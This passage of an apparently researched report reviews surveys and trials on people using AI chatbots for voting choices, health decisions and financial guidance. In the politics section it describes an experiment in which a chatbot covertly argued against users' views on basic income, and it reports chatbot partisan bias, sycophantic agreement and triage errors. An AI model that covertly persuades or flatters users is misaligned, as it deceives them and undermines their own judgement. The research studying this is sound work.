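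Because of these refusals, voters have to say what they care about before the chatbot will match candidates to it. That seems a reasonable way to divide the work, but chatbots don't always follow it. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

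Suspicion of bias is another likely reason. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot built on a voting advice application, a questionnaire that compares a person's policy views with those of the parties. In interviews with ten participants, many said they withheld trust because such systems can be untruthful and because the chatbot didn't disclose its sources or training. Their distrust may be justified. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* describes an analysis in which ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can also differ between users, although the researchers who found this said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

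Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness before each launch, and two of them scored 95% and 96% in the spring. A model scores poorly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. A model could score well and still match a voter with the wrong school board candidate.

In Verasight's poll, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate. Partisan suspicion probably explains little of this discomfort, because if people mainly feared that chatbots lean to one side, we would expect supporters of the other side to be far more uncomfortable. People in both parties may still distrust the companies for other reasons.

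A chatbot can also be biased towards its user's views. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select points that reinforce the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. The West Virginia man had noticed this and called ChatGPT a people pleaser.

### Long ballots and unknown candidates

All of these reasons are weaker for races further down the ballot. Americans often vote for judges, school board members and county officials in the same election as a governor or senator, and many of these candidates run without a party label. Most voters already know which candidate is closer to their values in the best-known races, but they may have no idea in a contest for county judge. That is a factual question a chatbot can help answer.

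The alternative to a chatbot is also worse in these races. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that few voters will spend hours researching their options in the county clerk's office. Many would otherwise guess, leave the contest blank or copy a friend. The information that exists is also hard to find. In the AP-NORC survey, 37% of adults said it was easy to find factual information about the midterm candidates and their positions, down from 45% before the 2024 election.

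One Californian used Claude because 61 people were running for governor. He uploaded his ballot, asked for candidates who matched his values, narrowed the race to two Democrats and asked how to vote strategically. He filled in the whole ballot in under half an hour. A Baltimore man spent one hour researching his vote, compared with about 20 hours for his previous one. He photographed his ballot, asked Claude only for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and voted from the summary on the spot.

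ChatGPT often leaves out candidates when asked who is running for state office. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search with common questions about voting. In late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In a second round in January and February, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses, which mainly covered Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. But when they asked ChatGPT who was running, it left out declared candidates for 88.9% of questions about governor's races, 35.7% of those about attorney general races and 28.6% of those about secretary of state races.

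Arizona accounted for most of the gaps, because at least nine people had declared for governor and others were still filing. Lists should be easier to complete once the ballot is final, and voters can supply the names by uploading a photograph of it. Even then, chatbots find more information about some candidates than others. Velez expects them to benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. In the West Virginia Senate race, ChatGPT could summarise the incumbent's record on immigration in detail but had found little from her opponent. It told the voter so and didn't assume that the opponent held standard Democratic positions.

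### Chatbots made for voters

Researchers have tried to avoid unreliable sources by building chatbots that draw on vetted election information. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. During the 2024 election, its developers tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used the guide, while a comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred.

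People who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards supporters of the other party. The candidates they chose also matched their policy preferences more closely than in the comparison group. This closer match is the most relevant result for decisions because it suggests that the guide affected whom people picked as well as what they knew. It could also mean that some people adjusted their stated preferences to fit a candidate they already liked.

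*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a national survey in which a significant share of American adults were open to using AI for voter information, though concerns about accuracy and bias persisted. Participants rated the nonpartisan, source-grounded guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, which suggests that much of the suspicion of chatbots depends on where their answers come from. The guide's effect on turnout is less certain, because people who say they intend to vote don't always do so.

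A similar experiment found less effect on voting. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly gave Californian voters either a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or the ordinary digital version of the guide. They surveyed participants three times in the weeks around the election. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions, made them less overconfident and, for those who knew little, made information seem easier to find. It had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or which way they voted.

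The comparison groups may explain part of the difference. In the BallotBot experiment, both groups had the same official information, so it tested only the effect of getting that information through a chatbot. The Ballotpedia experiment compared vetted information with whatever people would have used anyway. If the information matters more than the conversation, the Ballotpedia guide should have the larger effect.

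*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Just before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers gave American registered voters AI-written material refuting false claims of election fraud. The material made people less confident in the rumours, both immediately and when the researchers contacted them again after the election. An article worked about as well as a conversation with a chatbot, but only a tenth of the 5,432 participants were assigned to read articles, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

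### Can a chatbot move people who only want information?

One-sided answers could still influence a voter who never asks for a recommendation. Many earlier experiments found chatbots highly persuasive, but in nearly all of them researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

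Researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a normal chatbot. The second used a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, without disclosing that it was doing so. The third group used the normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their view.

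The researchers measured opinion with three questions. They treated one, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal and calculated how many votes would have moved in the direction the chatbot argued for.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in the hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
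| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The open conversation moved opinion by about a third of that spread, and the covert arguments moved it by about a thirtieth. The covert arguments' effect on opinion was just large enough to be statistically significant, but the one-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance.

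The effect was small partly because people seldom saw the covert arguments. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest from the chatbot and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 40% of the covert group had still never seen basic income mentioned, and the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

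But low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only the people who received them, we can estimate the effect on those people by dividing the overall effect by that figure (0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067). The result is about twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings for the topic received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention in a conversation about something else probably does little to persuade people.

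The covert arguments also made participants somewhat more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would presumably lose more users. But participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train the model to be more persuasive.

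The covert condition resembles asking a chatbot for help with a household budget and getting a remark about politics. When a voter asks about a judicial candidate, however, the whole conversation is about the choice, and the voter may have no existing opinion. Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and that their views are the hardest to change. That seems more likely to hold for a Senate race than for a race between two unknown judges.

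A smaller test in the same study comes closer to the judicial voter's situation. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account of social media. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert arguments and about half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, a difference of 0.101 remained. A chatbot that gave slanted answers to voters who had raised the subject themselves could therefore well influence them, even if they had asked only for information.

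## Health: from looking up symptoms to skipping the doctor

Few surveys about news or politics cover what people did after reading a chatbot's answer. Health surveys can, because people usually remember whether they saw a doctor after asking about a symptom. Three recent American surveys with probability samples cover what people ask AI about their health, and two also cover what people did next.

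### Three estimates of who asks

The June 2026 Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues gave the highest estimate of AI use for health, 34% of adults. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) reports that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. The lowest figure comes from a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with the cost of health care. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 25% have used AI for health information or advice.

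| Survey | Dates | Adults surveyed | Period asked about | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | "Ever use" | Chatbots, for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Past year | AI tools or chatbots, for physical or mental health | 32% |
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | None stated | AI tools or chatbots, for health information or advice | 25% |

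The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. Gallup's figure is lower partly because its survey came first. In a separate poll in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, growth would explain only about two of the seven points between Gallup's figure and KFF's.

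Question wording probably explains more. KFF asked about physical and mental health separately, and Pew listed eight reasons, so both gave people more reminders than a single general question would. Only 20% of adults said yes to Pew's single February item on "medical advice". A question that offers a range of frequencies can raise the figure. Verasight's *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*, a June 2025 survey of 510 people, found that 49% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. But 20% had done so only once or twice, and some of them might have said no to a yes-or-no question.

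Gallup also counted more kinds of AI. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 61% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had used a general chatbot, and 55% had used AI built into a web search. So some of the people in Gallup's figures may have read a search summary without ever opening a chatbot.

AI is still rarely the first place people look for health information. YouGov found in July 2026 that 8% of Americans had turned to AI tools first in the previous three months, compared with 24% who had turned first to search engines and 22% to healthcare professionals.

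The gap between using chatbots for information and using them for decisions is narrower in health than the general surveys suggest. In the Pew survey, 25% of adults use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF similarly found that 27% use AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. In both surveys, the group who say they use AI for the decision is about 60% as large as the group who look up symptoms. KFF also found that 19% of adults had used AI to understand and compare treatment options, which can help with a decision.

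### Before the visit, after it and instead of it

Most people who consult AI about their health seem to do so alongside a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 59% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said they had used it to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they had done so after seeing one, so at least 15% gave both answers. Younger users were more likely to research beforehand (69% of those under 30, compared with 43% of those aged 65 or over).

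In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 59% of recent users agreed with "I prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor", one of twelve possible reasons for using AI. A person could agree with that and never book an appointment, so these answers don't show that 59% saw a doctor that month.

Someone who consults a chatbot before a visit may already have decided to go, but its answer can still affect the visit. Almost half of users (46%) said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that people sometimes asked for referrals or changed their medication because of what ChatGPT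 told them.

In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, a smaller group, 14% of recent users, said there had been a time when they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. This is one of the closest survey measures of reliance because it covers both an action and its cause. But respondents have to know what they would have done without the AI's answer, and some of those who said yes might have put off the visit anyway.

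West Health also reports that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", which is probably a misreading of the same question. The 84% and the 14% add up to 98%, so the 84% are most likely the people who answered no, and the remaining 2% or so gave no answer. Those who answered no would include people who had no reason to see a doctor that month.

### Where the 14 million comes from

Both publications say the 14% represents about 14 million American adults. They also say 25% of adults, or about 66 million people, have used AI for health information or advice, but 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million.

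If 14 million people are 14% of recent users, the projection implies a different base of about 100 million. The 66 million figure implies about 264 million adults (66 million ÷ 0.25), so recent users would be about 38% of them.

Other results from the survey point to nearly the same figure. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* lists the share of respondents who had asked AI about each of seven health topics in the past 30 days. Gallup also reported figures for six of these topics among recent users. If the first set covers all adults, dividing its figure for any of the six topics by the matching figure for recent users gives the share of adults who are recent users.

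| Topic | All adults | Recent users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Interpreting medical information | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| A diagnosis or condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Mental health | 10% | 24% | 42% |

The number of respondents also fits, since Gallup asked 2,407 people, or 43% of its unweighted sample, about skipped visits. If 40% of adults are recent users, 14% of them is between 14 and 15 million people, so the 14 million figure is about right for recent users. The mistake is to apply the 14% to the 66 million.

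It is unclear how more people could have used AI for health in the past 30 days than have ever done so. The 25% may come from a separate question about "healthcare" information, and people who had asked only about diet or exercise may have answered no. Neither publication explains the discrepancy. The news site PhillyVoice reported the 25% as use in the past 30 days, which can't be right if 40% of adults were recent users.

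About 5% or 6% of all adults skipped a visit because of AI in a single month. The margin of error on the 14% should be about two percentage points after allowing for weighting, so the true number could be from 12 to 17 million people. Gallup didn't ask how serious their problems were, and some may have made a sensible choice, such as staying home with a cold.

### Why a missing follow-up proves little

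KFF asked people who had used AI for health information whether they later followed up with a professional. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Only 234 people in the sample had used AI for mental health, so that figure has a margin of error of 8 percentage points, but the difference is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it.

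People go without seeing a doctor for many reasons, and some see one on a chatbot's advice, so these figures don't show that chatbots made the decision for half of their users. Hypothetical examples of four people with swollen knees show how the two surveys would classify different cases.

| What happened | Followed up with a doctor? (KFF) | Skipped a visit because of AI? (Gallup) | Did the AI answer change what the person did? |
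|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener cancels her appointment after a reassuring answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her neighbour, who never meant to see a doctor, looks up the cause out of curiosity | No | No | No |
| A man learns that he should see a doctor but can't afford to | No | No | No |
| A woman who had planned to wait reads that she should go, and goes | Yes | No | Yes |

KFF's question groups the gardener with two people whose behaviour AI didn't change. Gallup's question correctly identifies her but doesn't count the woman who saw a doctor because of a chatbot. Gallup reported no matching figure for people whom AI persuaded to see a doctor, so its survey can't show whether AI reduces doctor visits overall.

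KFF's follow-up figures also include people whose symptoms went away and people who had just seen a doctor and wanted a test result explained. On mental health, 9% of adults had used AI to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and many of them may not have been considering professional help.

Young adults are more likely than older ones to ask AI about their health and then not see a health professional. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share of older adults. Since 36% of adults under 30 had asked, about 58% of those who asked did not follow up (21 ÷ 36), compared with 42% of users of all ages. For mental health, the share among young users is 57% (16 ÷ 28), about the same as among users of all ages. So young adults are more likely to ask about mental health and not follow up mainly because more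 of them ask.

Many of these young people may have had no doctor to follow up with. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over.

### Speed, privacy and cost

Most people who ask AI about their health do so because it is quick. In the Gallup survey, 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly, and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. In the KFF survey, 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason, and 28% said a major reason was receiving test results before they could discuss them with a provider.

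KFF also found that 41% of users said a major reason they used AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Looking something up at this point belongs to the "intelligence" phase of a decision in Herbert Simon's scheme.

Some people find it easier to ask AI about their health than to ask a person. In the KFF survey, 36% of users said a major reason they used AI was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. In the Gallup survey, 18% of recent users had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

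Many of the same people also worry about a different kind of privacy, the security of their personal data. In the KFF survey, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of users had uploaded some, such as test results or a doctor's notes, and 65% of those who had done so were concerned about its privacy. Kaleva and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with 18 American users, aged 18 to 45, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the risks to their data because they found the answers useful, but they were more worried about abortion questions, which could have legal consequences in some states. Some also thought chatbots were of limited use for serious conditions.

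Lower-income users are more likely to turn to AI because of the cost of care. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Across all recent users, 14% gave this reason and 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit. KFF similarly found that cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, compared with 19% of all users.

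Poorer people are less likely to use chatbots for health. In the Pew survey, 28% of lower-income adults did so, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. Even so, combining the two surveys, which define income differently, suggests that about 9% of poorer adults use AI for health because they can't afford a doctor (0.28 × 0.32), compared with about 1% of the richest (0.48 × 0.02).

People who use AI because they can't afford a doctor would have missed the visit anyway, so they should answer no to Gallup's question about skipped visits. Without the chatbot, they would have used a search engine, asked a relative or done nothing. The people most likely to skip a visit because of AI are those who could have gone, but only with some expense or inconvenience. They include some of the 27% who did not want to pay and some of the 21% who had no time to make an appointment.

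### Acting on advice without strong trust

About a third of recent users in the Gallup survey trusted the accuracy of AI health information at least somewhat, including only 4% who trusted it strongly. Another third neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third distrusted it. Eleven percent of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

Most of the people who skipped a visit must therefore have lacked strong trust. Even if everyone in the 4% had skipped one, they would account for only 4 of the 14 percentage points, and the remaining 70% or so of those who skipped a visit would have had weaker trust or none.

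Trust also looks higher in other surveys, such as KFF's, in which 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. The answer choices may explain part of the difference. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* shows that Gallup offered a neutral option, which a third of recent users chose. "A fair amount" also expresses only modest trust. Among the users KFF surveyed, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health, but just 19% were very satisfied.

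Modest trust can be enough when the alternative is expensive. Suppose the gardener would have to pay $200 to see a doctor, and would consider a missed serious problem as bad as losing $5,000. On these figures, the visit is worth the money only if the chance of a serious problem is above 4%:

break-even chance = cost of the visit ÷ cost of missing a serious problem = 200 ÷ 5,000 = 0.04

She thinks the chance is 6%, so she plans to go. Then a chatbot tells her that the swelling is probably harmless. Suppose it gives this answer in 90% of harmless cases, but also in 40% of serious ones. Few people would strongly trust such an adviser. Even so, the answer should lower her estimate:

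chance of a serious problem after reassurance = (0.06 × 0.40) ÷ (0.06 × 0.40 + 0.94 × 0.90) = 0.028

At 2.8%, the visit is no longer worth $200 to her, so she cancels. If good insurance had reduced the price to $20, the break-even chance would have been 0.4%, and she would have gone despite the same answer. Few people do this arithmetic, but it shows how cost and weak trust can combine, because high prices make more decisions close enough for an unreliable answer to change them.

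People may also trust themselves to sort good advice from bad, and so not need to trust the chatbot much. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether its health information was true, compared with 51% of people who used it occasionally or never.

NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people who lack regular access to care. They may also have fewer ways to check its answers.

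In an earlier survey of 297 people recruited through Prolific, 63 had used chatbots for health (Yun and Bickmore, 2025, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*). Of those 63, 30 (48%) had followed the advice and 12 (19%) had cross-checked the information. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, although people trusted chatbots about as much as these other sources. Because the sample of chatbot users was small, the 48% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Still, the result suggests that people were more hesitant to act on a chatbot's advice than on other online advice, and that lower trust wasn't the reason.

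### A trial of laypeople's choices

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, with 1,298 British adults, of whether chatbots help people choose better care. The chatbots did not improve participants' choices.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as a persistent headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers.

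The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the comparison group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

People using chatbots chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time, not significantly different from the comparison group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed an improvement of up to about six percentage points, but a large one is unlikely. Chatbot users did worse at naming relevant conditions, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the comparison group.

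The models did much better when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In a sample of 30 exchanges, 16 participants left relevant details out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which invited narrow answers. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

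Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the answers. The models' answers included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. This is a reason to doubt the confidence that most regular users expressed in the KFF poll.

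People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. If real patients do the same, some of those who skip a visit after consulting a chatbot should have gone, though they might have made the same mistake with a search engine. The trial can't show how often this happens, because participants were not ill or frightened and did not have to pay for the care they chose.

The models tested are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubt that higher scores alone would help real users, because the tested models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for human participants. An AI model playing the patient chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well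 above the rate for people.

### Cautious models and skipped visits

More recent tests, which had no human participants, found that chatbots mostly err by recommending too much care. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 descriptions of psychiatric problems and asked how soon the person needed care. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97%) recommended more urgent care than the case required. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that 88% of models' errors also recommended too much care. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognised only 13.4% of the cases that people could safely manage at home, and the best alternative prompt raised this to 29.8%.

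If chatbots are so cautious, it is surprising that millions of people skip visits because of them. One possible explanation is that the tests supply every relevant symptom in a single message, whereas real users leave some out. Many of Gallup's respondents had also used AI search summaries, which may be less cautious. People may also give more weight to the reassuring part of an answer than to its advice to see a doctor. The 14% counts only skipped visits, so cautious chatbots could have sent more people than that to the doctor without affecting Gallup's figure.

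A test of ChatGPT Health found the opposite error. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The paper points out that no clinician checks the advice before it reaches the patient, and that wrongly telling someone to wait can prevent life-saving treatment, while wrongly telling someone to go mainly adds to the use of health services. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) dispute the 51.6% figure because the test required a multiple-choice answer and kept the model from asking clarifying questions. Patients don't use chatbots that way, and a model that can't ask about missing symptoms can't correct one of the main failures in the British trial.

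Programs designed to ask the right questions may therefore help more than general chatbots do. In an article for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) summarises a study in which a dedicated symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health care more appropriately. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a Google trial with 5,960 American adults. People who used an AI agent built to prepare them for a medical appointment more often felt ready for it, and confident about what to ask, than people who used a chatbot with minimal instructions. The trial didn't test whether they chose the right care. In the Gallup survey, only 4% of recent users had used an AI symptom checker.

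## Money: wide use of online research, little confidence in AI

Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports on a Gallup survey that asked whether people seeking help with money had looked things up, asked a relative, paid a professional or asked a chatbot. Three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those people had asked AI tools. Gallup surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 or over from its probability-based panel in March and April 2026, in partnership with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice.

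| Source | Used by people who sought guidance | All adults with at least some confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Own internet research | 73% | not reported |
| Family members | 35% | 62% |
| Professional financial advisers | 32% | 79% |
| Friends | 23% | more than half |
| AI tools | 18% | just under 30% |

PLANADVISER's *Younger Adults Favor Self-Directed Financial Guidance Over Advisers, per Edward Jones* reports that only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise on money. It is also the source of the confidence figures for family.

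The percentages for use cover only the three-quarters of adults who sought guidance, so about 14% of all adults had asked AI about money (0.18 × 0.75 = 0.135), although InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) gives 18% as the share of all adults. The true figure may be higher than 14%, because someone who searched for mortgage rates and read the AI summary would probably have called that internet research.

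### Confidence without use

People don't simply use the source they trust most, so low confidence in AI may not fully explain its low use. Relative to their confidence in each, Americans use AI more than professional advisers. About 24% of all adults had consulted an adviser (0.32 × 0.75) and 79% had confidence in advisers, a ratio of less than a third. For AI, the figures were 14% and 30%, a ratio of nearly a half.

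More than half of the adults with some confidence in AI did not ask it about money, even assuming that everyone who did ask had some confidence in it. Distrust can't have stopped these adults. Some needed no guidance that year, and others presumably preferred another source.

FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a study for the UK's financial regulator, surveyed 5,026 British consumers from an online panel in April 2026 about what kept them from using AI to manage money. Respondents could pick up to three barriers. The most common was distrust of what AI would do with their data, at 59%. Some 42% preferred to talk to a human, 42% felt they could manage without outside help, and 41% distrusted the information AI provides.

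A general question about confidence may also exaggerate how differently people treat advice from AI and from a professional. FINRA Foundation's *The Machines Are Coming* describes an experiment in which a probability sample of 1,033 American consumers read the same financial statements. Half believed that AI had written them, and half believed that a professional had. According to FINRA's *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?*, 34% trusted projections of share and bond performance under the AI label and 33% under the professional one, whereas the gap in Gallup's survey was roughly 50 points. The professional label did raise trust in information about home ownership.

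### Age and the price of an adviser

Younger adults use AI more and advisers less.

| Generation | Asked AI (of those seeking guidance) | Saw an adviser (of those seeking guidance) | At least some confidence in AI (all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (21 to 29) | 26% | 14% | 32% |
| Millennials | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| Gen X | 16% | 34% | 27% |
| Baby boomers | 7% | 55% | 15% |

Price probably explains part of this pattern, as it does in health. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, notes that the cost of an adviser often deters younger adults. A $500 fee for a financial plan would be 10% of the savings of a 25-year-old with $5,000, but only 0.1% for a retiree with $500,000. The retiree also has more to lose from a poor plan. In an earlier Edward Jones study, cost was the main obstacle for people without an adviser, at 46% (InvestmentNews, *Amid volatility,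 Americans stay optimistic*).

People who ask chatbots about money cite speed as a reason more often than price. In *Data*, El Issa describes a June 2026 Harris Poll of 2,003 American adults for the personal finance website NerdWallet. Of those who had asked a chatbot about money, half wanted a quick answer, 28% wanted an answer without judgement, and 22% said a chatbot was more affordable than a human expert.

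Edward Jones has about 21,000 advisers, so it has an interest in the results. One of its executives told InvestmentNews that the research reaffirmed the importance of human advice. Gallup's sampling gives some protection against bias in the figures on use and confidence, but the conclusions about the value of advisers need more caution. Gallup's *Money and Meaning* (2026) reports that advisers had the strongest association with "financial fulfillment" of any source of guidance, after allowing for age, gender, income and net worth. But the fulfilment scale includes having a clear plan for one's money and feeling confident about managing it, which are things people pay advisers for. People who already feel in control of their money may also be more likely to hire an adviser.

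### Who answers for bad advice

Some people may hold back from using AI because nobody has to answer for what it tells them. In American law, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest and monitoring the client's affairs throughout the relationship. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests first, for example by recommending the more expensive of two identical funds to collect a commission. Brokers have a separate standard of conduct.

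"There's no AI that is a fiduciary," the financial planner Bobbi Rebell told Morga. She added that AI doesn't know the user's life or ask all the questions. The second objection is weaker, since human advisers also depend on what clients tell them, and a chatbot could be trained to ask more. It still wouldn't be a fiduciary, because a chatbot isn't a person or firm that can owe a legal duty, and a company that offers a general chatbot doesn't ordinarily take on each user as an advisory client.

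The user therefore bears the loss. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to put a $5,000 bonus into shares with an expected return of 7%, when she owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22%. After a year, she can expect to be $750 worse off than if she had paid off the card ($1,100 in interest minus $350 in returns). If a professional adviser who knew about the debt had given her the same advice, she might have had a claim against them.

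However, a fiduciary duty doesn't guarantee good advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found poor advice, conflicts of interest and misconduct among human advisers. The duty mostly affects what a client can do after getting bad advice.

British consumers care about being protected when they use AI for money, but often don't know whether they are. In the FCA survey, 67% were highly concerned that AI would leave them unprotected if something went wrong. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for money, 32% said clear rules on protection, the most common answer. But only 40% knew that people who take investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot have no formal route to redress. Among those who already use AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they could take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service or require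 the firm to consider it fairly, compared with 21% of all consumers.

### Do explaining and recommending stay apart?

Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT, encourages people to use AI "to explain and define", for example how an index fund differs from a mutual fund. A definition is easy to check and doesn't depend on personal details the user might forget to mention. People who understand the terms can also ask an adviser better questions.

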